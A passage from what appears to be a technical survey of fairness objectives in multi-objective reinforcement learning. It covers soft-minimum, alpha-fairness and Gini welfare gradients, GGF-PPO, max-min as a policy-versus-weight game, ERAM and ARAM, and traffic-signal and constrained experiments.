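The gradient weight depends only on a recipient's rank. A recipient slightly below the next one gets the same weight as one far below, whereas the soft minimum and alpha-fairness take the size of the gap into account. The advantage is that the ranking of policies stays the same when a constant is added to all returns or they are all multiplied by the same positive factor. The disadvantage is that the function still has a kink wherever two returns tie. In the tent problem with weights 2/3 and 1/3, the slope is 1/3 on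 one side of the peak and −1/3 on the other. The learner that started at 0.45 moves to 0.483, then keeps alternating between 0.517 and 0.483, which is closer to the peak than before.

### How strong the parameter has to be

The table scores the three policies under each function. Alpha-fairness appears in its normalized form, and bold marks the policy that each function prefers.

| Welfare function | A (2, 9, 9) | B (3, 3, 10) | C (3, 4, 5) |
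|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **6.67** | 5.33 | 4.00 |
| Soft minimum, $c = 0.1$ | **−4.90** | −6.15 | −7.02 |
| Soft minimum, $c = 1$ | 2.00 | 2.31 | **2.59** |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | **5.45** | 4.48 | 3.91 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 3$ | 3.30 | 3.59 | **3.75** |
| Gini, weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | **4.38** | 3.50 | 3.13 |
| Gini, weights 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 2.99 | 3.40 | **3.45** |

With mild parameters, all of these functions choose A, the policy with the lowest minimum. The soft minimum switches to C when $c$ passes about 0.59, and alpha-fairness switches when $\alpha$ passes about 2.35. Gini welfare with weights that shrink by a constant factor switches when that factor passes about 5.7. With a mild parameter, each function penalizes inequality but still favors making the worst-off recipient worse off if the others gain enough.

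When the learner can also mix policies, the functions fail in different ways. If the one-state problem is changed so that action 1 gives rewards of (1, 0) and action 2 gives (0, 3), the max-min policy takes action 1 three quarters of the time and gives both recipients an expected reward of 0.75.

| Objective | Probability of action 1 | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | (0, 3) |
| Soft minimum, $c = 1$ | 0.48 | (0.48, 1.57) |
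| Soft minimum, $c = 10$ | 0.72 | (0.72, 0.83) |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.50 | (0.50, 1.50) |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 3$ | 0.68 | (0.68, 0.97) |
| Gini, weights 1 and 1/2 | 0 | (0, 3) |
| Gini, weights 1 and 1/10 | 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) |

The soft minimum and alpha-fairness approach the max-min policy gradually but never reach it. Maximizing Gini welfare gives exactly the max-min policy if the first weight is more than three times the second, and gives recipient 1 nothing if it is less.

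Gini weights can reproduce leximin's ranking of two vectors if they decrease steeply enough. Suppose each weight is $r$ times the next. Sort both vectors, and let $\delta$ be the gap at the first position where they differ and $M$ the largest gap at any later position. The later weights add up to less than $1/(r-1)$ times the weight at the first difference, so $r = 1 + M/\delta$ is always enough. For A and C, this gives 6, slightly above the actual threshold. But the weights then shrink quickly. With 16 recipients and a ratio of 6, the smallest weight is about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ of the largest. In the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks normally use, that recipient's contribution to the gradient is lost to rounding.

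The parameter makes no difference when recipients are interchangeable, such as identical taxis in one fleet. A policy can then shuffle who plays which role, so that everyone expects the average return, which is 6.67 under A. Shuffling never lowers welfare, because the welfare function is concave and does not depend on which recipient gets which return. Tu and colleagues prove that a policy that maximizes the average and treats these recipients interchangeably is optimal for every function in their class, which includes max-min, Gini welfare and normalized alpha-fairness. This result applies to expected returns, but in any single run of the shuffled policy A, some recipient still gets about 2.

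### From a welfare function to a policy gradient

The same procedure can optimize any of these functions. Let $W$ be the welfare function and $\pi_\theta$ a policy with parameters $\theta$, for example a neural network. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta W\big(v(\pi_\theta)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, \nabla_\theta v_i(\pi_\theta), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial W}{\partial v_i}.$$

The factor $g_i$ is the weight from the previous subsections: $w_i$ for the soft minimum, $v_i^{-\alpha}$ for alpha-fairness, and the weight for recipient $i$'s rank for Gini welfare. The other factor is the ordinary policy gradient for recipient $i$'s rewards,

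$$\nabla_\theta v_i(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_i(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where the advantage $A_i(s,a)$ is how much better recipient $i$ does on average if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as usual. Putting the two together,

$$\nabla_\theta W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\sum_{i} g_i A_i(s_t, a_t)\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

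This is the usual policy gradient with a weighted advantage in place of the ordinary one. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and average each recipient's return.
2. Compute the weights $g_i$ from these averages.
3. Estimate each recipient's advantages and add them up with these weights.
4. Update the policy, discard the weights and start again.

Suppose the current policy is C, and in some state an action has advantages of +1, −1 and −2 for the three recipients. The sum is −2, so an ordinary learner would take the action less often. The soft minimum with $c = 1$ gives the action a weighted advantage of 0.67 − 0.24 − 0.18, or about 0.24, so a learner maximizing the soft minimum would take it more often.

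The weights have to come from returns over whole runs, not from the returns the learner expects from the current state onwards, as the earlier example of states X and Y shows.

*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a gradient estimate for alpha-fairness. For each recipient, it multiplies the sampled return by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions, sums these products over runs, and divides by the recipient's total return to the power $\alpha$. The division makes the estimate sensitive to sampling error when returns are low. At $\alpha = 3$, if a recipient's true average return is 1 and the sample average is 0.8, the weight is almost twice what it should be.

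Giving a standard algorithm the fairness score as its reward is easier, but it can fail badly. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) tested this on a simulated cell tower that scheduled transmissions for eight users, with $\alpha = 2$ fairness as the objective. A standard value-based learner and a standard policy gradient both received the fairness score as their reward at each step. Neither beat a scheduler that chose users at random, but a learner that used the chain rule did. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same weighted advantages for several agents that learn in turn.

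### GGF-DQN and GGF-PPO

The 2020 paper by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to generalized Gini welfare, which it abbreviates as GGF.

The first is DQN, or deep Q-network. DQN trains a neural network to predict the return that follows each action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns from its own predictions: the training target for an action is the reward it brought plus the discounted prediction for the best action in the next state. GGF-DQN predicts a vector with one entry per recipient, and its target is

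$$r + \gamma\, \hat Q(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} G_w\big(r + \gamma\, \hat Q(s', a')\big).$$

The network predicts vectors because the Gini welfare of a total isn't the reward's welfare plus the future's welfare, so a network that predicted welfare directly could not build its target in this way. GGF-DQN has two weaknesses. It applies the welfare function after each transition, before averaging over chance, so it optimizes the expected-welfare surrogate mentioned earlier. It also learns a deterministic policy. In the problem with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 3), it would have to take the same action every time, and one recipient would get nothing.

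GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C use the chain rule instead. A2C and PPO both train an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that predicts returns. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. In the Gini versions, the critic predicts one return per recipient. The algorithm stores the starting states of its runs, averages the critic's predictions over them, and sorts the averages to assign each recipient's weight. These versions optimize the intended objective and can learn randomized policies.

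Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms in three simulations:

- In species conservation, a manager looks after sea otters and the abalone they eat, with five actions such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. The recipients are the two species, and a test run covers ten years. The ecologists who built the original model had rewarded the manager with the lower of the two species' scores at each step.
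- In traffic control, one controller sets the lights at an intersection with eight lanes. The recipients are the four directions of traffic.
- In data center control, one controller divides bandwidth among 16 computers that share a network with 20 switches. Unlike the others, this problem has continuous states and actions.

Each Gini weight was half the previous one. The results are averages over 50 training runs for the first two problems and 20 for the third, using networks with two layers of 64 units. In all three problems, the Gini versions scored higher on Gini welfare than the original algorithms and had a lower coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, a measure of inequality). In the conservation problem they also raised the density of the scarcer species. The Gini versions generally had somewhat lower average performance. GGF-PPO had the best Gini score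 in the traffic problem. GGF-DQN did well on conservation but fell behind on traffic, and the paper suggests this is because the harder problem needed randomized policies. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference to GGF-PPO in the traffic problem.

These tests show that the algorithms can reduce inequality, but they give little evidence about whether the algorithms protect the worst off. They use a ratio of 2 between weights, which also led to the choice of A in the first table. With two recipients, this ratio lets a learner take one unit from the worse-off recipient whenever the other gains more than two. With 16 computers, the worst-off one gets about half of the total weight, so a loss to it is worthwhile if each of the other 15 gains slightly more than it loses. The authors repeated the conservation experiment with a ratio of 10 and reached similar conclusions,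 but they did not report results at that ratio for the 16 computers.

### One network for many weights

With GGF-PPO, the designer must choose the weights before training and retrain to change them. In their 2026 paper on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train one network for the whole range of weights. They build on the Envelope algorithm, which takes a weight vector as an extra input and learns to maximize the corresponding weighted sum of returns. During training, the algorithm draws new weights at random and reuses old experience to learn under those weights.

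The paper presents three algorithms. F-MDQ replaces the weighted sum in the Envelope algorithm with Gini welfare. FN-MDQ also adds accumulated rewards to the state. FNS-MDQ extends FN-MDQ by sampling actions from a learned distribution.

The paper's proof that fair policies also maximize some weighted sum of returns has a gap. It finds a best policy for each ordering of the recipients separately, but never shows that a single policy works for all orderings. The result still follows if randomized policies are allowed, because the set of achievable value vectors is then convex. The paper's proposition about memory shows only that policies with memory do at least as well as those without, and objectives based on expected returns don't need memory in any case.

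The training target of FNS-MDQ, as written in the paper, also does not capture the benefit of randomizing between actions. It applies Gini welfare to each action's returns separately, then averages the results, weighted by the actions' probabilities. With weights 0.8 and 0.2, the payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score 0.2, so a coin flip between them also scores 0.2. But the coin flip's expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), so its true welfare is 0.5.

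The paper compares the three versions with Envelope and two other algorithms that learn sets of policies, over five training runs each. The test problems were species conservation, a 5 × 5 grid where an agent collects gold, gems and stones, and an online store that decides which of seven products to advertise. In the last two, the recipients are resource types and products, so fairness means balanced collection or balanced sales. The new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare scores in all three problems, and FNS-MDQ was usually the best. In the grid, FNS-MDQ had the highest welfare despite more unequal returns because it collected more in total.

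The paper also reports hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies covers. In the grid, FNS-MDQ's hypervolume was 2.44 million, against 1.75 million for Envelope. In the online store, both had a hypervolume of 10.6 billion, with a spread of about 2 billion between runs. The methods work only with a finite list of actions, which rules out the data center problem.

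In the other 2026 paper, on adjusting policies at run time, Siddique and colleagues use a related method. They train a separate network on the original policy's runs to score each action by its effect on Gini welfare. When the system runs, these scores raise or lower the original action probabilities. An operator can thus change the fairness objective without retraining the original policy, although the new network needs training.

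### The linear program for Gini welfare

If the model is known and small enough, a planner can find the best policy without gradients. For alpha-fairness and the soft minimum, the problem is convex over visit frequencies. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) sets out this approach for welfare criteria in general. For Gini welfare, a linear program is enough. Since $G_w$ is a minimum over all assignments of weights to recipients, the planner can maximize a number $z$ subject to

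$$z \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i(d) \quad \text{for every assignment } \sigma,$$

together with the usual conditions on the visit frequencies $d$. Every constraint is linear, but there is one for each of the $n!$ assignments, so their number grows even faster than exponentially. Three recipients need 6, ten need 3,628,800, and the 16 computers in the data center would need about 21 trillion.

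A different formulation avoids this. Let $L_k$ be the sum of the $k$ lowest returns. Then

$$G_w(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, L_k(v), \qquad L_k(v) = \max_t \Big[ k t - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, t - v_i) \Big],$$

with $w_{n+1} = 0$. For C, $L_2$ is 7, and the formula reaches 7 at $t = 4$, where it equals 8 − 1. Replacing each $\max(0, t_k - v_i)$ with a new variable $u_{ki}$ that has to be at least 0 and at least $t_k - v_i$ makes the whole problem linear again, with about $n^2$ constraints for the welfare function. For 16 recipients that is 256. *Exact algorithms for OWA-optimization in multiobjective spanning tree problems* (2009) credits the technique to Ogryczak and Śliwiński and uses it to choose networks of connections. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng applied linear programming to Gini welfare in decision processes in 2013.

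The trick requires weights that do not increase with rank, since otherwise some of the differences $w_k - w_{k+1}$ are negative. *Robust Min-Max (Regret) Optimization using Ordered Weighted Averaging* (2023) proves for a closely related problem that weights favouring the worst outcomes give a linear program, while weights favouring the best outcomes make even approximate solutions intractable to find in general.

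When the model is unknown, Mandal and Gan's learner estimates it from experience and plans with the most favourable model that is still plausible. For Gini welfare, their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ runs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ and does not depend on the number of recipients. However, the planning step uses the formulation with $n!$ constraints, and its running time grows like $n^{O(n)}$. They leave a faster method to future work. The formulation with $n^2$ constraints should help here too, since it changes only how the program represents the welfare function.

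## Max-min learning as a game between a policy and a weight player

Max-min can be written exactly as a game that works with ordinary learning algorithms. An imagined opponent, the weight player, sets a weight on each recipient's return, and the policy maximizes the weighted sum. This formulation comes from the linear program that Zhang and Shah used for planning.

### The linear program and its dual

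The linear program chooses visit frequencies $d(s,a)$ and a number $z$:

$$\max_{d \ge 0,\; z} \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \le \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \;\text{ for every recipient } i,$$

together with the usual conditions on $d$. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the original. If the original has a solution, both have the same optimal value. The dual variables act as prices for the constraints. Here they are a weight $w_i$ for each recipient and a number $V(s)$ for each state:

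$$\min_{w,\, V} \; \sum_s \mu(s) V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge \sum_i w_i r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \;\text{ for every } (s,a),$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They add up to 1 because raising $z$ by one unit gains one unit in the objective and costs $\sum_i w_i$ at the constraint prices, and at the optimum the two must balance.

With the weights fixed, this is the standard linear program for an ordinary learning problem with the single reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and $V(s)$ is the best weighted return from state $s$. The dual therefore reduces to

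$$\min_w L(w), \qquad L(w) = \max_\pi \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\pi).$$

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) derive this form in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and prove that $L$ is convex and piecewise linear. Each deterministic policy gives one linear function of the weights, and $L$ is the pointwise maximum of these functions. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a learner can find the best weights by moving downhill on $L$.

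Any choice of weights gives an upper bound on the max-min value. If A, B and C are the only policies, equal weights give $L = 6.67$, attained by policy A, so no policy or mixture can guarantee every agent more than 6.67. Weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) lower the bound to 3.35, and weights of (1, 0, 0) lower it to 3, which is the max-min value.

### Swapping the order of max and min

The lowest entry of a vector is also its lowest weighted average, because the average is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest entry. The max-min problem is therefore a zero-sum game with payoff $\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi)$, which the policy tries to raise and the weight player tries to lower. The dual describes the same game with the weights chosen first:

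$$\max_\pi \min_w \sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) \;=\; \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i v_i(\pi).$$

Moving second is an advantage in most games, so the left side could be smaller than the right. The classical minimax theorem rules this out if both players choose from convex sets and the payoff is concave in the maximizer's choice and convex in the minimizer's. Byeon and colleagues point out that returns are not concave in a policy's action probabilities, so the theorem does not apply directly.

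Suppose a run consists of two doors in a row. Opening both gives a reward of 1, and leaving either closed ends the run with a reward of 0. One policy opens neither door and gets 0, and another opens both and gets 1, so their average return is 0.5. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that opens each door it reaches with probability 0.5, so its return is only 0.25. Averaging their visit frequencies gives a policy that opens the first door half the time and always opens the second when it gets there, so its return is 0.5.

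Returns are linear in visit frequencies, which range over a convex set, so the theorem applies to the game written in terms of visit frequencies, and the result carries over to policies. This argument needs the full set of central policies, so the swap can fail for agents that act separately or for a neural network too small to represent every policy.

A solution of the game is a saddle point, a policy and a weight vector such that neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. The policy at a saddle point is a max-min policy. But as the first section explained, an ordinary learner with the right weights may still settle on an extreme policy. An example in the 2024 paper has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The optimal weights are equal, and with them the learner may learn to always take the first action, even though always taking the third would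 be better for the worst-off agent.

Park and colleagues fix this by giving the policy a bonus for randomizing, equal to a coefficient $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With $\tau = 0.5$, the policy takes each of the first two actions 42 per cent of the time and the third 16 per cent of the time, which gives each recipient 1.42 per step, compared with the best possible value of 1.5. With $\tau = 0.05$, the policy almost never takes the third action and comes very close to 1.5.

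### Training on the current worst-off recipient

The most direct way to play this game is to find the recipient with the lowest return, train the policy on that recipient's rewards, and repeat. The previous section showed a gradient learner that jumped between 0.45 and 0.55 in the problem where the actions give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A learner that trains fully in each round does worse, with a lowest return of 0 every time. It starts with action 1, which gives recipient 2 nothing, so it switches entirely to action 2, which gives recipient 1 nothing, and then it switches back.

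The average over the rounds is still (0.5, 0.5), the max-min solution. Researchers call it average-iterate convergence when the average of the policies approaches a solution, although the policies themselves may not. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy approaches a solution.

The difference matters when deploying the result. One way to use the average is to store every policy and draw one at random at the start of each run. In this example, that is the earlier coin flip, which leaves one recipient with nothing in every run. With a small table of states, one can instead average the visit frequencies and compute a single policy from them. This isn't practical for neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their policies.

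The problem remains even if the weight player moves gradually. Let $p$ be the probability of action 1 and $w$ the weight on recipient 1. The payoff is $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$, so the policy raises $p$ at a rate of $2w - 1$ and the weight player lowers $w$ at a rate of $2p - 1$. With infinitely small steps, $(p, w)$ circles the solution (0.5, 0.5) forever. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 2 per cent per round until $p$ or $w$ reaches 0 or 1.

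*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that this behaviour is general. In zero-sum games whose solution has both players mixing over all their options, players using any of a large family of learning rules keep returning close to where they started and never settle. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to many games whose payoffs are neither concave nor convex.

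One remedy is to change the game by giving the weight player an entropy bonus too. The bonus, with coefficient $\tau_w$, pulls $w$ towards 0.5 and makes the players' strategies spiral inwards. In this example, a $\tau_w$ below 1 is enough if the step size is smaller than $\tau_w$. A smaller $\tau_w$ keeps the game closer to max-min but needs smaller steps.

Other remedies keep the original game. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an "optimistic" update, in which each player treats the latest gradient as a forecast of the next one. According to the paper, methods that simply follow the slope of the minimum guarantee only an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so guaranteeing a tenth of the error takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) presents learning dynamics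 whose last iterate converges in zero-sum games without regularization.

### Park and colleagues' smoothing method

The 2024 method finds the weights by moving downhill on $L$. It doesn't need a model of the environment, but it needs the slope of $L$, and $L$ has no formula. The method estimates the slope by trying out nearby weights:

1. Run the current policy and store what happened.
2. Draw 20 small random changes to the weights. Make 20 copies of the Q-network, which predicts weighted returns, and train each copy for one step with its own changed weights.
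3. Use each copy to estimate the best weighted return from the starting states, and fit a straight line to the 20 results. The slope of the line is the estimated slope of $L$.
4. Discard the copies, move the weights downhill, adjust them so that they are non-negative and add up to 1, and train the main network with the new weights.

In this double loop, the inner loop estimates the slope and the outer loop moves the weights. Steps 2 and 3 use Gaussian smoothing, which replaces a function with its average over random nearby points. The average is smooth even where the original has a kink, but for a convex function it is never lower than the original, so the method minimizes a slightly different function.

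One test used a maze with one item of type 1 and three of type 2, placed near different exits, with the two item types as the recipients. The method collected 0.96 items of type 1 and 2.88 of type 2 on average. A learner trained on the average reward collected 0.76 and 2.56. A deep Q-network trained to maximize the expected minimum collected 0.64 and 0.60, because its training target stayed at zero until it happened to collect both types.

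They also tested it on a simulated junction with more traffic from the north and south. The weight player settled on weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The lowest return among the four roads was −1,455, compared with −1,837 for the expected-minimum learner and −2,397 for the average-reward learner. In tests with different numbers of copies, the method needed about 20 for a good estimate.

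No copies are necessary. If the policy is optimal for the current weights, raising the weight on recipient $i$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises the weighted return by $\varepsilon v_i$, and adapting the policy to the new weights adds almost nothing more. The slope of $L$ with respect to $w_i$ is therefore $v_i$, the return that recipient $i$ gets from the current policy. With a policy entropy bonus, the same is true of the smoothed version of $L$. Later methods use this shortcut.

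### ERAM

ERAM (Entropy-Regularized Adversary for Max-min) is a single-loop method from Byeon and colleagues' 2025 paper. In each round, it collects runs with the current policy, estimates each recipient's return, and then updates both players once.

The policy step is the weighted-advantage update from the previous section, with the weight player's current weights in place of the welfare function's gradient. The deep learning version uses PPO with a small entropy bonus. For small problems with a table of states, the paper uses the natural policy gradient, which has a closed form. This update raises the old action probabilities to a power slightly below 1, multiplies them by an exponential of the predicted weighted returns, and rescales them to sum to 1.

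The weight player picks the weights that maximize

$$-\lambda \sum_i w_i v_i \;+\; \lambda \tau_w H(w) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, w_{\text{old}}),$$

where $H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i$ is the entropy of the weights and $\lambda$ is a step size. The first term favours recipients with low returns, and the second favours spreading the weight. The third is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_i w_i \log (w_i / w_{\text{old},i})$, which penalizes moving far from the old weights. The solution is

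$$w_i \;\propto\; w_{\text{old},i}^{\,\beta}\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1-\beta}{\tau_w}\, v_i\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda \tau_w},$$

where $\propto$ means that the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Computing this takes one line of code and needs no extra networks. For policy C, with returns (3, 4, 5), $\lambda = \tau_w = 1$ and equal starting weights, the first update gives weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the second gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13.

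If the returns stay fixed, the weights settle where another update changes nothing. Setting $w = w_{\text{old}}$ gives $w_i = e^{-v_i/\tau_w} / Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{-v_j/\tau_w}$. These are the soft minimum weights from the previous section, with $c = 1/\tau_w$. To see that ERAM's objective is the soft minimum, substitute $\log w_i = -v_i/\tau_w - \log Z$ into the payoff:

$$\min_w \Big[\sum_i w_i v_i - \tau_w H(w)\Big] = \sum_i w_i \big(v_i + \tau_w \log w_i\big) = -\tau_w \log \sum_i e^{-v_i/\tau_w} = \mathrm{softmin}_{1/\tau_w}(v).$$

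Regularizing the weight player with entropy thus replaces the minimum in the max-min objective with the soft minimum of sharpness $c = 1/\tau_w$, and the earlier error bound becomes $\tau_w \log n$.

With $\tau_w = 0$ and no penalty for changing the weights, the weight player puts all the weight on the agent that is currently worst off. Byeon and colleagues observe that GGF-PPO does this when its Gini weights are (1, 0, ..., 0), and that it then guarantees only average-iterate convergence.

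The paper proves last-iterate convergence for ERAM in small problems, provided that the weights move more slowly than the policy. But the theorem, like its extension to estimated returns, also requires

$$\tau\, \tau_w \;\ge\; \frac{12\, n\, (r_{\max} + \tau \log m)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $m$ is the number of actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. In the paper's smallest test problems, with two recipients, two actions, rewards of up to 20, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.05$, $\tau_w$ would have to be at least 30 billion. Returns in these problems never exceed 400, so such a weight player would keep the weights equal to about seven decimal places and the policy would simply maximize the average. The condition also rules out making both coefficients small, which is what a close approximation to max-min requires.

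The tests used $\tau_w = 0.05$, far outside the range of the theorem, so the evidence that ERAM converges at useful settings is experimental. On 150 random problems with two to four states and up to six recipients, the gap to a saddle point shrank quickly. In three smaller problems that the paper shows in detail, ERAM settled near the optimal value, while the smoothing method kept oscillating.

### ARAM's reference weights

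The entropy bonus pulls the weights towards equality, which Byeon and colleagues consider too crude. Their second algorithm, ARAM (Adaptively Regularized Adversary for Max-min), pulls them towards a reference vector $\rho$ instead. If $k$ is the recipient who did worst in the previous round,

$$\rho_i \;\propto\; \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\, r_i\, r_k \,]\big).$$

The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits. The update is the ERAM update with an extra factor $\rho_i^{\,1-\beta}$, and the weights settle at $w_i \propto \rho_i\, e^{-v_i/\tau_w}$. This is meant to give more weight to recipients whose rewards go together with those of the worst off, so that the policy improves several low returns at once.

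The paper describes $\rho$ as capturing correlation, but the formula does not subtract the averages, so the result depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose two roads have constant rewards of −1 and −3 for waiting. The products are 3 and 9, and the reference puts more than 99 per cent of the weight on the second road, which is worse off. If two recipients instead have rewards of 1 and 3, the first is worse off, but the products are 1 and 3, and the reference puts 88 per cent of the weight on the second. The factor $e^{-v_i/\tau_w}$ can correct this if $\tau_w$ is small enough. The paper offers no convergence proof for ARAM, so a designer with positive rewards would need to check that it does.

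### Traffic-signal experiments

The main experiments simulate one junction of four roads with four lanes each, where a single controller chooses the signal phase. Each reward is the negative of the total waiting time. In Base-4 the recipients are the four roads, and most of the traffic runs between north and south. Asym-4 makes the flows less symmetric, and Asym-16 uses the same flows as Asym-4 with the 16 lanes as recipients. The scores are the lowest average return over 32 runs, computed for each of five trained policies and then averaged.

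| Algorithm | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | **−1,160** | **−2,696** | **−15,043** |
| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Smoothing method (2024) | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Average-reward DQN | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

The comparison with GGF-PPO is the most informative, because GGF-PPO uses the same learner as ERAM and ARAM and differs only in how the weights change. In Base-4, the worst-off road's return was 20 per cent better under ERAM than under GGF-PPO, and 33 per cent better under ARAM. In Asym-16, ERAM's lead over GGF-DQN is under 3 per cent, even though GGF-DQN targets the expected minimum and cannot randomize. The paper gives no spread across the five training runs for these scores, so small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better.

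The order of averaging also affects the results. The 2024 paper averaged each road's return over the five trained policies and then took the minimum. By that measure, the smoothing method scores −1,455 in Base-4, only 68 behind ERAM, compared with 294 under the newer measure. Averaging first hides unfairness when the policies neglect different roads. The newer measure is more relevant because a city would install one controller, not an average of five.

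ERAM trains much faster than the smoothing method and uses far fewer parameters to update the weights. In Base-4, training took 111 minutes with ERAM, 122 with GGF-PPO and 346 with the smoothing method. In Asym-16, it took 356, 394 and 1,125 minutes, respectively. With four recipients, ERAM used 13,704 network parameters for each weight update. The smoothing method used 274,084, which is 20 copies of a network of the same size plus the four weights. ERAM needed 65 more parameters for each additional recipient, for a total of 14,484 with 16 recipients.

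Byeon and colleagues chose settings for each scenario from nine values of $\lambda$ and seven of $\beta$. In Base-4, ERAM's lowest return fell to roughly −6,000 at the worst settings, far below every baseline, while ARAM's stayed between about −1,300 and −1,700. ERAM did badly when $\beta$ was near 0, which the paper treats as a test of removing the penalty for moving the weights. But for a given $\lambda$, a $\beta$ near 0 also means a very large $\tau_w$, which keeps the weights nearly equal, so the test does not separate the effect of removing the penalty from the effect of nearly equal weights.

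The problem is too large for the linear program, so nobody knows how far ARAM is from the true max-min value. The baselines are all learning algorithms and include no conventional signal controller. The tests use a single simulated junction, so it is unknown whether the controller would push queues onto other streets, or whether several controllers could learn together. The objective treats roads and lanes as the recipients, not drivers. Ten drivers who each wait one minute count for more than one driver who waits nine minutes, so the worst-off driver may be in a lane that the objective treats as well off. The simulator also gives exact waiting times, which real sensors do not.

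ARAM scored highest in all three of the paper's smaller tests. In the sea otter and abalone problem, it scored 31, while ERAM, GGF-PPO and the smoothing method each scored 27.

### Hard constraints

The game also suits the limits that designers often place on a policy, such as a power budget. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) treats finding a policy that satisfies several constraints as a zero-sum game in which the opponent picks the constraint that the policy does worst on. *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) combines constraints with max-min fairness.

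Suppose the return on each constraint signal $l$ must be at least $C_l$. A power budget becomes a constraint on minus the power used. The dual problem then has a price $u_l \ge 0$ for each constraint in addition to the weights:

$$\min_{u \ge 0,\; w} \; \Big[ \max_\pi \Big( \sum_i w_i v_i(\pi) + \sum_l u_l v^c_l(\pi) \Big) - \sum_l u_l C_l \Big],$$

where $v^c_l$ is the expected return on signal $l$. The policy still solves an ordinary learning problem with a single reward. The difference is that the weights must add up to 1, so more weight on one recipient means less on the others, whereas the prices have no upper limit. A price rises for as long as the policy violates the constraint, and it falls towards zero when there is room to spare. The theory assumes that at least one policy satisfies all the constraints with some slack, which keeps the optimal prices finite.

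In the problem with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 3), suppose action 1 uses one unit of power and the budget is 0.5. The policy can then take action 1 only half the time instead of three quarters, so the returns are (0.5, 1.5) and the lowest return falls from 0.75 to 0.5. All the weight moves to recipient 1, and the Lagrange multiplier on the power budget is 1, so an extra 0.1 units of power would raise the lowest return by 0.1.

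The method updates the weights and the constraint's Lagrange multipliers together by following their gradients. The gradient for each weight is that recipient's return, and the gradient for each multiplier is the amount by which the policy exceeds or misses the constraint. The learner predicts these returns with an extra output layer instead of a copy of the Q-network. The paper proves that the weights and multipliers converge geometrically in small problems, up to an error that depends on how well the learner has estimated the policy's values. In random problems with a known optimum, the method's error was 0.004, compared with 0.325 for ignoring the constraint and 0.657 for maximizing the average instead of the minimum.

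Park and colleagues also ran three larger simulations. The first heats and cools a building with 23 zones, where the recipients are the bottom, middle and top floors. The second controls a four-legged robot with a limit on energy use, where the recipients are the robot's speeds in two directions. The third is a 16-lane junction with a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. Each cell shows the cost and then the lowest return, averaged over five training runs.

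| Learner | Building (limit 180) | Robot (limit 50) | Junction (limit 70,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained max-min | 178.7; 639.8 | 28.3; 92.2 | 69,147; −25,229 |
| Constrained average | 171.4; 620.9 | 47.8; 83.0 | 67,887; −27,830 |
| ARAM | 276.9; 664.3 | 620.7; 101.3 | 88,748; −19,700 |
| Smoothing method (2024) | 202.1; 653.6 | 111.7; 92.7 | 73,162; −21,527 |
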